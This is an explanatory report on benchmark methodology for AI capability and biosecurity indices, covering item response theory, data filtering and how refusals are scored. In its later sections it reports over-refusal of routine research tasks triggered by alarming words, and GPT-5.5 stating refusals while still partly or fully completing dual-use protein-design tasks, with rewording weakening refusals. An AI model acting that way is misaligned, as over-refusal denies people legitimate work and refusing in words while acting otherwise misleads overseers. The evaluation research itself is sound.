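Results for individual questions are often unavailable, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses each model's overall score on each test. It covers 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. The method became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a public measure of general capability. The index now combines 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

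The slope of a whole test mostly reflects how much its questions differ in difficulty. The slope is steep when the questions are all about equally hard, because a model that improves a little starts to pass most of them at once. The score rises gradually if they range from easy to very hard.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the ARC-AGI puzzle test has a slope of 0.21.

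| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI, so the same percentage means different things on the two tests. By the formula above, a score of 60% puts a model at about 150.5 ECI points on WeirdML and about 147.3 on ARC-AGI.

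Ho and colleagues originally used least squares, which finds the one set of abilities and difficulties whose predictions come closest to the actual scores. The current index uses a Bayesian fit, which starts with very wide ranges of possible values and gives more weight to combinations that better account for the scores. It makes no assumptions about a model's developer, release date or computing budget. The fit usually produces 4,000 complete sets of plausible values. A model's ECI is its average across these sets, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. If the method's assumptions hold, there is a 90% chance that the model's true position lies inside that interval.

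The fit also has to allow for noise, because two equally able models won't get exactly the same score. Epoch AI gives each test its own noise level, which is highest for scores around 50% and shrinks towards either end. If scores on a test typically vary by ten percentage points around 50%, they vary by about six around 90% and three around 98%. But the curve flattens even faster than the noise shrinks, so a near-perfect score is a poor guide to a model's exact ability. On a test with a slope of 0.1, that variation amounts to about 4 points of ability at 50%, 7 at 90% and 14 at 98%.

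This helps explain why a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. Epoch AI applies this rule after putting the model's results on a common 0-to-1 range. Once a model qualifies, the fit uses all its scores, including any near the extremes. A perfect score would imply infinite ability, so the fit uses 99.9% instead.

The resulting intervals are several points wide. In September 2026, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (interval 159.0 to 164.9). The intervals overlap almost completely, so it is very uncertain which model scores higher.

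Scores also change when Epoch AI adds results and refits the index. OpenAI's o3, at its high setting, scored 144.3 in one edition and 146.8 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Comparisons between models should therefore use scores from the same edition.

### The zero and the unit are conventions

Item response theory doesn't determine the zero or the unit of its scale, so someone has to choose them, as Celsius did for temperature. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope.

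Ho and colleagues anchored their scale to a test, giving the commonsense-reasoning test WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65, o3 2.51 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81. The ECI is instead anchored to two models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Converting from one scale to the other takes only arithmetic. On the first scale, o3 was 0.70 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 was 0.84 above it, so o3 was about 83% of the way between these two anchors. The anchors are 20 points apart on the second scale, which puts o3 16.7 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 146.7. This is close to the 146.8 that Epoch AI later published.

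The anchors have no credible intervals because their positions are fixed by definition, not because Epoch AI measured their abilities perfectly. The interval for any other model describes its position relative to the anchors.

The scale's zero is arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than a score of 130. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the absolute values as meaningless by themselves. Differences between scores are meaningful because, on any given test, a rise from 100 to 110 multiplies a model's odds by the same amount as a rise from 140 to 150. There is no maximum score. If Epoch AI chose new anchors, every number would change, but the order of the models and the relative sizes of the gaps would stay the same.

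Readers can interpret a score more easily by converting it back into expected results on a familiar test, as in the table above. Ho and colleagues also compared their estimates of models' abilities with an outside measure, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ability accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. That comparison concerned general capability, and a scale of hazardous knowledge may not match an outside measure of danger equally well.

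### What whole-test scores leave out

Using whole-test scores lets Epoch AI include far more tests, but it has drawbacks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one test into two similar halves would roughly double the weight of its questions. The ranking could then change even though the questions and answers stayed the same.

Ho and colleagues think very new tests look harder than they are, because few models do well on them at first and most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Mistakes in the answer key distort the upper end of the curve. If a faulty key limits scores to 90% and the test's slope is 0.1, the formula places any model that reaches the limit about 22 points above the test's difficulty, even if its knowledge should place it higher.

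The method also assumes that one ability number is enough to describe a model, but Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse than predicted on a test that includes images.

### The Bio Capabilities Index

In June 2026, SecureBio introduced its Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as the ECI, along with a public dashboard of biology results. The dashboard covers more than three years of models on over a dozen measures. Its tests include VCT and ABC-Bench, but SecureBio doesn't specify in its announcement which results go into the index or give index scores for individual models. The index probably draws mainly on SecureBio's own tests. It may also include tests by others, since Cai has described an earlier version of the dashboard as showing those too.

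SecureBio has an important advantage over Epoch AI because it runs every model itself under the same conditions. Many of the scores in the ECI come from developers or test creators, who don't always use the same harness. SecureBio can also run the same models on old and new tests, which strengthens the links between the tests.

Its disadvantage is that a biology index has fewer tests to draw on, so each one matters more. For example, VCT, MBCT and HPCT all use the same all-or-nothing format. If the index includes all three, a model good at that format could benefit three times from the same skill. This is much like the split-test problem that Ho and colleagues described.

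Scores on the Bio Capabilities Index and the ECI are not interchangeable, even for the same model. The two scales are based on different tests, and ten points on one may not represent the same improvement as ten points on the other.

The American and British government evaluators who assessed Kimi K3 combined their cyber results using a related method, which CAISI describes as inspired by item response theory.

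### Which questions still separate the models?

An index built from whole-test scores can show that a test has become too easy, but it can't show which questions are still useful. That takes question-level results and a measure of how much each answer reveals. For the two-parameter formula, the measure is:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

P is the model's chance of answering correctly. For a given slope, information is highest when P is 50%, because the result is then hardest to predict. A question that the model gets right 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much information, and one that it gets right 99% of the time gives about a twenty-fifth. At the same P, doubling the slope quadruples the information.

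A question is therefore informative only for models of a certain ability, so WMDP can still be useful for small models. A question that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, doesn't help compare them.

Choosing the most informative questions can make a test much shorter. In an adaptive test, a program picks the most informative question for its current estimate of the model's ability, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions were enough to recover the full score on several of their safety tests, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. Adaptive tests would save time for biology evaluators, who may have only days with a model before its release, and would expose fewer private questions.

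Such estimates are unreliable when they are based on few models. Educational tests often have thousands of test-takers, far more than even the 192 models in that study. If every stronger model in a small group happens to get a question right and every weaker one gets it wrong, the best-fitting slope for that question is infinite, though another group of models might not split this way.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked for this by splitting their models into two halves and fitting each half separately. They took the 25 questions with the highest slopes in one half and compared them with the same questions' slopes in the other. On two of the tests, the slopes in the other half were only 28% and 38% as high. After they added assumptions that discouraged extreme values, the figures rose to 68% and 76%. Most published biology comparisons involve far fewer models: Justen tested 27, Cai and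 colleagues 15, and Liu and colleagues 8. Slopes for individual questions estimated from any one of these smaller studies would be very unreliable.

Pooling results from several studies would help put tests on one scale, but evaluators usually publish only total scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the result for every question. For a hazardous-knowledge test, evaluators could keep the questions private and release only a table showing which question numbers each model answered correctly.

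In RAND's study of dual-use biology tests, published on August 6, 2026, Ellison and colleagues applied item response theory to individual tasks and used a taxonomy to interpret what the tasks involve. They call the tasks that still separate models a "discriminating frontier", and they say the difficult tasks behind the recent gains have a theorised relevance to real-world risks.

An average can make progress look slower than it is when gains are concentrated in one part of a collection of tasks. Suppose models already solve 70% of the tasks, so only the other 30% can still separate them. If the success rate on that 30% rises from 20% to 50%, the overall average rises by only nine percentage points.

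Ellison and colleagues' word "theorised" is also important, because item response theory uses only models' scores. It can identify the tasks that separate newer models from older ones, but it cannot confirm that those tasks matter for real-world risk.

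## Is hazardous knowledge one quantity or several?

A single scale can predict a model's score on a test the model never took only if one ability drives the scores on all the tests. Ho and colleagues assumed this for simplicity and acknowledged that it isn't true. The assumption works fairly well for models trained on similar material, but it fails when a developer deliberately removes one subject.

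### Hazardous knowledge usually rises with general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely WMDP scores followed general ability. For 26 chat models, they combined scores on 12 ordinary tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's general capability score.

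They then compared the ranking by that score with the ranking on each part of WMDP. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 for biology, 0.86 for cybersecurity and 0.81 for chemistry. (The published figures are negative because the study gave better scores to models with less hazardous knowledge.) The WMDP rankings correlated about as strongly with the computing power used in training. The ordinary tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A combined score is less noisy than a single test, which explains some of the difference, but WMDP still behaved much like another test of general ability.

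Those models are now old, and most of the newer figures are for general benchmarks. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. The paper treats this result as partly a weakness of the benchmarks, since many of them measure the same thing.

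High correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. To see why, suppose a model's biology score is the sum of its general ability and a separate biological component, and that the two vary independently. Then:

correlation between biology score and general ability = G / √(G² + B²)

G is the standard deviation of general ability among the models, and B is that of the biological component. In a sample of old and new models, G might be 10 and B might be 4, which gives a correlation of 0.93. Among the current leading models, G might be 3. If B is still 4, the correlation falls to 0.60, even though biology is no more independent of general ability than before. Ren and colleagues' sample ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the best open-weight models of early 2024,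 so their correlations probably overstate how well general ability would rank today's leading models on hazardous knowledge.

### Evidence for more than one ability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked at what remains after removing the main component from the data behind its index. That component accounted for about half of the variation, and its weights were all positive. A second, much smaller component was borderline significant. Its weights were positive for tests of operating a computer and doing office work, and negative for some visual tests and the hardest part of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models on this second component were all Anthropic's Claude models, hence "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

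Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In what it calls a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and scores rise together only because developers work to improve all of them. Epoch AI considers the second component weak evidence for the contingent world. For hazardous knowledge, this question matters more than the exact size of any correlation, because if the contingent explanation is right, the correlation lasts only as long as developers keep training their models on everything.

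Other studies also find a large general factor with exceptions. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests. Yet scores on HumanEval, a programming test, had a correlation of only 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge that was not one of the five. This pair roughly parallels cyber and biology, since hacking depends heavily on code and WMDP's biology questions depend heavily on recall. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, who found a general factor and a narrower one that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

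Two models can also rank differently in different hazardous domains. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Nova 2.0 Lite scored higher than Nova Premier on WMDP's chemistry questions (71% to 66%) but lower on its biology questions (82% to 84%). The gaps are roughly 20 and 25 questions, so chance could explain the reversal.

*FUSE* (2026) looks for a split within chemistry and biology. It classes 138 of its 3,773 questions as "enabling". Kimi K3 scored 14.8 points lower on these than on the full set, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku scored 16.8 points lower. *FUSE* concludes that general scientific skill overstates operational hazard knowledge. That may be right, but the same drops would appear if the enabling questions were simply harder. Two models with the same overall score but very different drops would be better evidence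 of a separate ability.

A 2026 extension of Epoch AI's index replaces the single ability with four: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and performance on older question-answering tests. It predicts scores left out of the fit considerably better than the one-ability version. But it groups the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP under scientific ability, together with GPQA and FrontierMath, so even four abilities do not separate hazardous knowledge from ordinary science. The division into these four is also somewhat fragile, because scores exist for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-takers and tests, and repeated runs produced the same abilities only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that a new model usually improves on its predecessor.

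### Removing biology from the training data

This evidence all comes from comparing existing models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead ran an experiment, training models from scratch with the same design and amount of text but filtering material related to biological threats out of some of the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the last 50 billion in a final stage with more scientific text.

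The filter began with a list of 6,178 biological terms. The "strong" version removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage and 9.4% in the final one. The "weak" version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a second program reviewed the flagged documents and restored about half of them. Even the most compute-intensive filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

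| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 "shortcut" questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP biology without visible options, 1,076 questions | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

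The strong filter sharply lowered biology scores but barely changed general scores. After correcting for guessing, its effect is equivalent to a loss of about 9 points of ability on WMDP and about 1 point on MMLU, on a scale with a slope of 0.1. If a single ability drove both scores, the two losses should have been about the same.

The shortcut questions are those that three other language models all answered correctly from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the whole test. With the shortcut questions removed, the filtered models still scored above the 25% expected from guessing, but their margin over it was about half the unfiltered model's. When the models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models fell to about the level of chance. Much of their remaining multiple-choice score therefore probably came from eliminating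 unlikely options rather than from knowledge of biology.

WMDP scores thus also reflect skill at taking tests, which can affect rankings. Google's Gemma 3 4B beat the unfiltered model by eight points on the full set of questions, but the two were level when the options were hidden. The strong filter appears more effective than the weak one on the full set and slightly less effective without the shortcut questions, although both differences are small.

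O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were less used to multiple-choice questions. Extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model by about two points each, leaving the gap between them at almost ten points. The filtered models also largely resisted relearning the missing material during long further training on it, which suggests that the knowledge was absent rather than hidden.

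The filtered models still did well on biology questions that came with a passage containing the answer. A filtered model with a search tool may therefore perform much more like an unfiltered one, at least where the missing facts are easy to find.

These models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once they passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions. Larger models may be able to work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in their training data. Moonshot's removal of cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that the approach can also reduce knowledge in one domain in a much larger model, but only Moonshot has reported results.

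### Equal scores, different threats

Consider three invented models with abilities in virology and cyber. For simplicity, the overall index is an average of the two.

| Model | Virology | Cyber | Index, equal weights | Index, virology counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 160 | 140 | 150 | 155 |
| Y | 140 | 160 | 150 | 145 |
| Z | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

With equal weights, all three models score 150. But on a virology test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, X would score about 73%, Z 50% and Y 27%. On a cyber test with the same difficulty and slope, X and Y would swap scores. Someone worried about a virus should therefore be much more concerned about X than Y, while someone defending a computer network should be much more concerned about Y.

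If a developer's policy requires stricter safeguards above 155 in either domain, X and Y need them and Z doesn't, but the index can't distinguish the three models. Epoch AI acknowledges the same problem with its own index, on which a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its field.

The last column shows that the order can also depend on which tests happen to exist. If an index contains three virology tests and one cyber test, X moves ahead of Y without either model changing. Biology has many more written tests than chemistry, so an index that included all of them would mostly measure biology, even though nobody had judged biology more dangerous.

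### Three remedies and the weights they imply

One remedy is to fit a separate scale for each domain, as SecureBio's index does for biology. Each scale measures only its own domain, which is what someone assessing a single threat needs. Scores on different scales can't be compared directly, so a score of 150 in both biology and cyber would not mean that a model knew as much about one as the other, or that the two threats were equally serious. Each scale also needs plenty of questions. *FUSE*'s question bank is large enough to estimate abilities within subdomains with standard errors of 0.09 to 0.16 in log-odds, or 1 to 2 points on a scale with a slope of 0.1, but few domains have that many questions. Weighting also remains an issue within each domain, since a biology scale made mostly of virology tests would mainly measure knowledge of virology.

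A second remedy is to fit several abilities at once. With two abilities, the basic formula becomes:

log-odds of a correct answer = a₁ × ability₁ + a₂ × ability₂ − d

Here d reflects the difficulty of the question, and a₁ and a₂ are its slopes for the two abilities. Fitting sets the slopes to the values that best explain the scores, so they describe how past models differed, not how much harm each ability could do. To rank models by a single number, someone would still have to decide how much each ability counts. The formula also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in the other, which is unrealistic for a project that needs both. The paper on the four-ability index tried a version that required every ability at once, but the fit did not converge.

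Fitting several abilities can be especially misleading for models trained on filtered data. In the four-ability index, WMDP's biology questions and ordinary science tests share one axis, scientific ability. A model trained without hazardous biology could still do well on the ordinary tests, so the index would give it a high scientific ability and predict a high WMDP score. Only testing the model on hazardous biology would reveal the mistake.

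The third remedy is to publish a profile beside the index, with a separate result for each domain. The index keeps whatever weights its tests give it, but readers can apply their own weights to the profile. A biosecurity official might look only at biology, while a developer deciding whether any safeguard needs strengthening might look at whichever domain is closest to its threshold. Weighting domains by expected harm would require estimates of how likely and how severe each kind of attack is, which knowledge tests don't provide.

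A profile is probably the best default, even though many people will quote only the index. Separate scales can supply its entries for biology and cyber. Statistical models that estimate several abilities at once are more useful for research until the data are less sparse. Willingness to answer needs its own entry, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that strictness in refusing is a distinct trait. Chemistry has too few tests for a reliable scale, so the profile can list the score on each test.

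## How should a refused question be scored?

A profile can list a model's knowledge and its willingness to answer separately, but models also refuse questions on the knowledge tests themselves. Evaluators have to score those questions or leave them out before comparing models. Their choice can change which of two models ranks higher, even when everyone agrees on how to mark every answer.

### Three rules and one example

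Most evaluators use one of two rules. Some count a refusal as a wrong answer. Others drop the refused questions and report the model's accuracy on the rest, which gives a refusal-corrected score. Less often, evaluators report a range, from the score with every refusal counted as wrong to the score with every refusal counted as right.

Suppose model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right. Model B refuses 35 of them and gets 44 of the other 65 right.

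| Rule | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as wrong | 60% | 44% | A, by 16 points |
| Drop refusals | 60% | 67.7% | B, by 7.7 points |
| Report the range | 60% | 44% to 79% | Undecided |

If *r* is the share of questions a model refuses and *s* is its accuracy on the rest, the range runs from *s*(1 − *r*) to *s*(1 − *r*) + *r*, so its width equals the refusal rate.

Dropping refusals is less fair than it seems, because here it compares B's accuracy on 65 questions with A's accuracy on 100. If A got 46 of those 65 right, or 70.8%, then A leads on the questions both models answered, even though B's corrected score beats A's total. A's other 14 correct answers would come from the 35 questions B refused, an accuracy of only 40%. Those questions lower A's total but are left out of B's corrected score, which is why B looks better.

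Comparing the models on shared questions fixes this, as long as the evaluator has the result for every question. It still leaves B's knowledge of the other 35 questions unknown. B would need 16 of them right to match A's total. If the ratio between the two models' odds of a correct answer were the same on both parts of the test, B would get about 13 right and finish on about 57%. That is a reasonable guess, but B's training might have made it unusually good or bad at exactly those questions. (A lead of two questions out of 65 could also easily be luck.)

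There is a good argument for counting refusals as wrong. *JMed48k* (2026), a set of questions from Japanese medical licensing exams, does this so that every model is scored on the same number of questions and none can raise its accuracy by abstaining on difficult ones. Under the refusal-corrected rule, a model that declined whenever it was unsure could score close to 100% while knowing very little.

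The argument for counting refusals as wrong is weaker for hazardous knowledge, because most refusals there come from a safety policy rather than from doubt about the answer. Counting them as wrong mixes the developer's policy into a measure of knowledge. It is still the right rule for measuring how much of the test a member of the public could get answered through the developer's service.

The range requires no assumption about the missing answers, but it is often too wide to rank the models. It can also be wider than necessary. On a test with four options per question, even a model that knew nothing about the refused questions would get about a quarter right by guessing, so the bottom of B's range would be about 53% rather than 44%.

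### Refused questions are not a random sample

Whether a model refuses depends heavily on what the question is about, so B's corrected score may not be a fair estimate of its score on the whole test. If B had refused 35 questions at random, the estimate would be fair but less precise.

Weidener and Brkić designed RefusalBench to isolate this effect, using 141 protein-design prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in a set request the same kind of work, but one concerns a harmless human protein, one a protein from a more dangerous organism, and one a protein from a regulated pathogen or a toxin. Across 19 models, the strict refusal rate was 20.0% for the harmless proteins, 33.6% for those from more dangerous organisms, and 41.8% for those from regulated pathogens or toxins. Refusal rates also varied with the kind of work. Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure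 of a harmless protein and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme.

*BioFirewall* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that had to screen genetic sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 of the 100 toxin stand-ins and 37 of the 100 harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18, respectively. Their detection rates therefore cover only the sequences they screened, roughly half of the total.

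Models are more likely to refuse the more hazardous questions, so dropping refused questions makes the test milder than its writers intended. A refusal-corrected score can be accurate for the remaining questions and still be a poor guide to the knowledge that most concerns the evaluators.

Dropping refusals doesn't always inflate a model's score, however, because hazardous-sounding questions are not always hard. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compared four models on eight medical and biological tests. Wherever Claude Fable 5 refused more than a negligible share of the questions, it ranked last with refusals counted as wrong and first with them dropped. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it refused or wrongly answered 258 questions, and the other three models all answered 215 of those correctly. With refusals dropped, it scored 96.6%, and the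 other models scored between 94.3% and 96.0%.

That comparison has the same flaw as the one between A and B, because Fable 5's score covers only the questions it answered, while its rivals' scores cover all of them. The flaw probably matters less here, because most of the missing questions were easy for the rivals, whereas the refused questions in the invented example were the hard ones. Without question-level results from other models, an evaluator can't know which case applies, so no fixed adjustment to a corrected score would work for every test.

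Refusals sometimes have little to do with hazard or difficulty. *BioSecBench-Refusal* paired 61 routine research tasks, adapted from published work, with 46 fictional tasks whose hazard was hidden in an attached file, such as a protein sequence. Most set-ups refused the routine tasks about as often as the hazardous ones, or more often. The routine tasks contained more alarming words, and the models seem to have reacted to those words rather than to the biology. Rephrasing a question could therefore change which models answer it without changing the knowledge it requires.

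Research on social bias shows that dropping refusals can hide a difference in how a model treats two groups. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three small models matched prompts about Americans and North Koreans. In the first of two datasets, one of the models, Llama 3.1, refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Auditors often delete refusals before scoring, which removes this difference from the results. When the researchers put the refusals back, most of the scoring methods counted them as unbiased, so the group with more refusals appeared to suffer less bias. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate beside the score for the answers. The equivalent for a biology test would be a refusal rate for each topic.

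The set of shared questions also shrinks as more models join a comparison. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) tested 52 models on SecureBio's refusal benchmark and found that the more cautious models mostly refused everything the less cautious ones did, plus more. If this were always true, the shared questions would be those that the most cautious model answered. But some models, notably two of xAI's Grok models, refused a different selection, and Anthropic's models refused conceptual questions more often than other developers' models did. Each such difference removes more questions from the shared set, so comparing two models at a time often keeps more data than comparing twenty at once.

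### What refusals do to an index

The damage is easier to judge on a common scale. Take a test with a slope of 0.1 and a model that would score 50% if it answered everything, which puts its ability exactly at the test's difficulty. Suppose it refuses 35% of the questions regardless of whether it knows the answers. Counting those as wrong lowers its score to 32.5%, and the formula for ability gives:

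ln(0.325 / 0.675) / 0.1 ≈ −7.3

The model's score drops about seven points without any loss of knowledge. As a rough comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on Epoch AI's general index.

The same refusal rate costs a more knowledgeable model more.

| Score with no refusals | Score with 35% refused and counted as wrong | Loss of estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 5 points |
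| 50% | 32.5% | 7 points |
| 80% | 52% | 13 points |

A model that knew every answer would still score only 65%, which is about six points above the test's difficulty. An index that counts refusals as wrong can therefore show progress slowing even as models improve, if their developers also tighten the safeguards.

Refusals can also shift the positions of models that never refuse. If some of the models that link a test to the others refuse many of its questions, their low scores make the test look harder than it is. The fit then overestimates the knowledge of any model that took only that test and answered every question.

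With question-level results, evaluators can do better by treating each refused question as missing and using item response theory to estimate a model's ability from the questions it answered. A model then no longer gains by skipping the hard questions. This is the statistical version of comparing A and B on shared questions, and it can use all the answers at once.

The estimate still assumes that the model's knowledge of the refused topics is consistent with its knowledge of the others, so it would be too high if the developer had also filtered those topics out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

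### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

The choice of scoring rule made a practical difference when SecureBio assessed two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 between April 2 and April 9, 2026. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for the assessment, so any refusals came from the model itself. SecureBio gave the newer version all four of its written tests, which cover virology (VCT), molecular biology (MBCT), high-concern human pathogens (HPCT) and rare specialist knowledge (WCB).

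| Test | GPT-5.5's score | Refused by GPT-5.5 | Models with a higher refusal-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% | None | None |
| MBCT | 56.2% | None | Claude Opus 4, which refused over half |
| HPCT | 64.7% | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%, and GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
| WCB | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which each refused about 16% |

On HPCT, GPT-5.5's 64.7% is practically its score on the whole test. Claude Opus 4, one of the two models above it, answered so few questions that its score on the whole test could be anywhere from under 10% to over 95%, a range far too wide to rank it against GPT-5.5.

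GPT-5.4 is harder to rank against GPT-5.5. It refused the same share of questions as the invented model B. If its corrected score was only just above GPT-5.5's, its range runs from about 42% to 77%, and GPT-5.5's score falls well inside it. But GPT-5.4 did answer about 65 questions, and GPT-5.5's results on those questions would show which model did better on them. If GPT-5.5 scored 70% on them, it would lead there despite its lower corrected score.

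On WCB, the models' ranking depends on how refusals are scored. If refusals are dropped, GPT-5.2 Pro scores 63.2%, GPT-5.4 scores 57.2% and GPT-5.2 scores 56.2%, all ahead of GPT-5.5. Counting their refusals as wrong lowers GPT-5.2 Pro to about 53%, roughly level with GPT-5.5, and the other two to 47% or 48%, below GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 Pro's corrected score has an uncertainty of 3.8 points, compared with 0.6 for GPT-5.5.

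SecureBio ranked the models by corrected score but faded any result in its charts where the model refused more than a quarter of the test. The HPCT chart also has a warning sign where the model refused more than 90%. These marks help readers notice weak evidence, but a faded point still looks like an estimate of the model's full score.

Refusals also limited what SecureBio could learn by talking to the model. Three biologists spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two versions. The model refused so often in two of the experts' own virology specialities that they found it difficult to establish how much it knew. On other subjects, it refused less and gave strong, accurate answers. It usually discussed concepts but withheld practical detail, which SecureBio thought would limit its help to novices more than its help to experts. Rewording a request sometimes weakened a refusal.

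### Refusals that still contain an answer

All three rules assume that a model either answers or refuses, but GPT-5.5 often did both. On ABC-Bench's screening-evasion task, it refused wholly or partly in 23% of attempts, but even then it typically submitted a partly correct answer.

The pattern was stronger on ABLE's protein-design tasks. GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run of the planning task, yet its average score was above zero. It would decline the request as worded, propose a less openly dual-use alternative, and then research a workflow that met many of the original criteria. In a task about choosing software, it declined to recommend a tool for the stated purpose but then named several correct ones "in general". In some runs of a task about preparing a protein structure, it refused but kept using its tools, and in a few of those runs it completed the task.

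None of the three rules handles these runs properly. Counting them as wrong gives no credit for correct work. SecureBio's refusal-corrected score excludes every run with a refusal statement, whatever the model did next, which left no runs to score for the planning task. Even the range is misleading, because its lower end is calculated as if the refused runs earned nothing, and some of them had already earned points.

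A better method is to grade what the model delivered and record separately whether it stated a refusal. BioTIER does part of this by having a jury of three language models decide whether a response contains the specific information the user requested. A full answer with a warning counts as an answer, and general background in place of the requested detail counts as a refusal. The jurors agreed unanimously on about 96% of the responses they graded. However, BioTIER did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gives a nonsense answer counts as having answered.

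RefusalBench sorts responses into five categories instead of two: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no usable response. It counts both direct and indirect refusals as strict refusals. On the highest-risk prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro strictly refused 17.0% of the time, partly complied 64.3% of the time and fully complied 16.2% of the time. Its refusal rate on these prompts is 17% if partial compliance counts as an answer and 81% if it counts as a refusal.

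Nine of the 18 leading models in RefusalBench refused fewer than half of the highest-risk prompts but partially answered at least a tenth. Only about a third of these partial answers cited a safety concern. The others may have been incomplete because the model was uncertain or didn't know. Weidener and Brkić point out that a partial answer could be anything from a complete protocol with a disclaimer to a harmless redirection, and their categories don't distinguish these.

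Even plain refusals can be hard to count. Kashif and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't", but their program at first missed 20 refusals in the second dataset because they contained a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. All 20 concerned North Koreans, so the model appeared to refuse prompts about North Koreans only 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans, when the correct figure was 1.76. On a knowledge test, a similar mistake would cause refusals to be scored as wrong answers without anyone noticing.

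### Model refusals and service-level filters

A refusal by the model and a block by the provider's filter look much the same to a user, but they provide different evidence. A filter can stop a question before the model processes it, so a block gives no information about what the model knows or how it would have responded.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* shows that most of a refusal rate can come from filters. It tested 16 set-ups, each pairing a model with a harness, and ran every task three times. Total refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. In one set-up, a filter blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%.

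GPT-5.5's 4% refusal rate doesn't show how often it would refuse these tasks on its own, because the filter blocked 40% of them before they reached the model. It refused about one in 15 of the tasks that did reach it. With the filter off, its refusal rate could have been anywhere from 4% to 44%, depending on how many of the blocked tasks it would have refused. Missing answers create the same kind of range.

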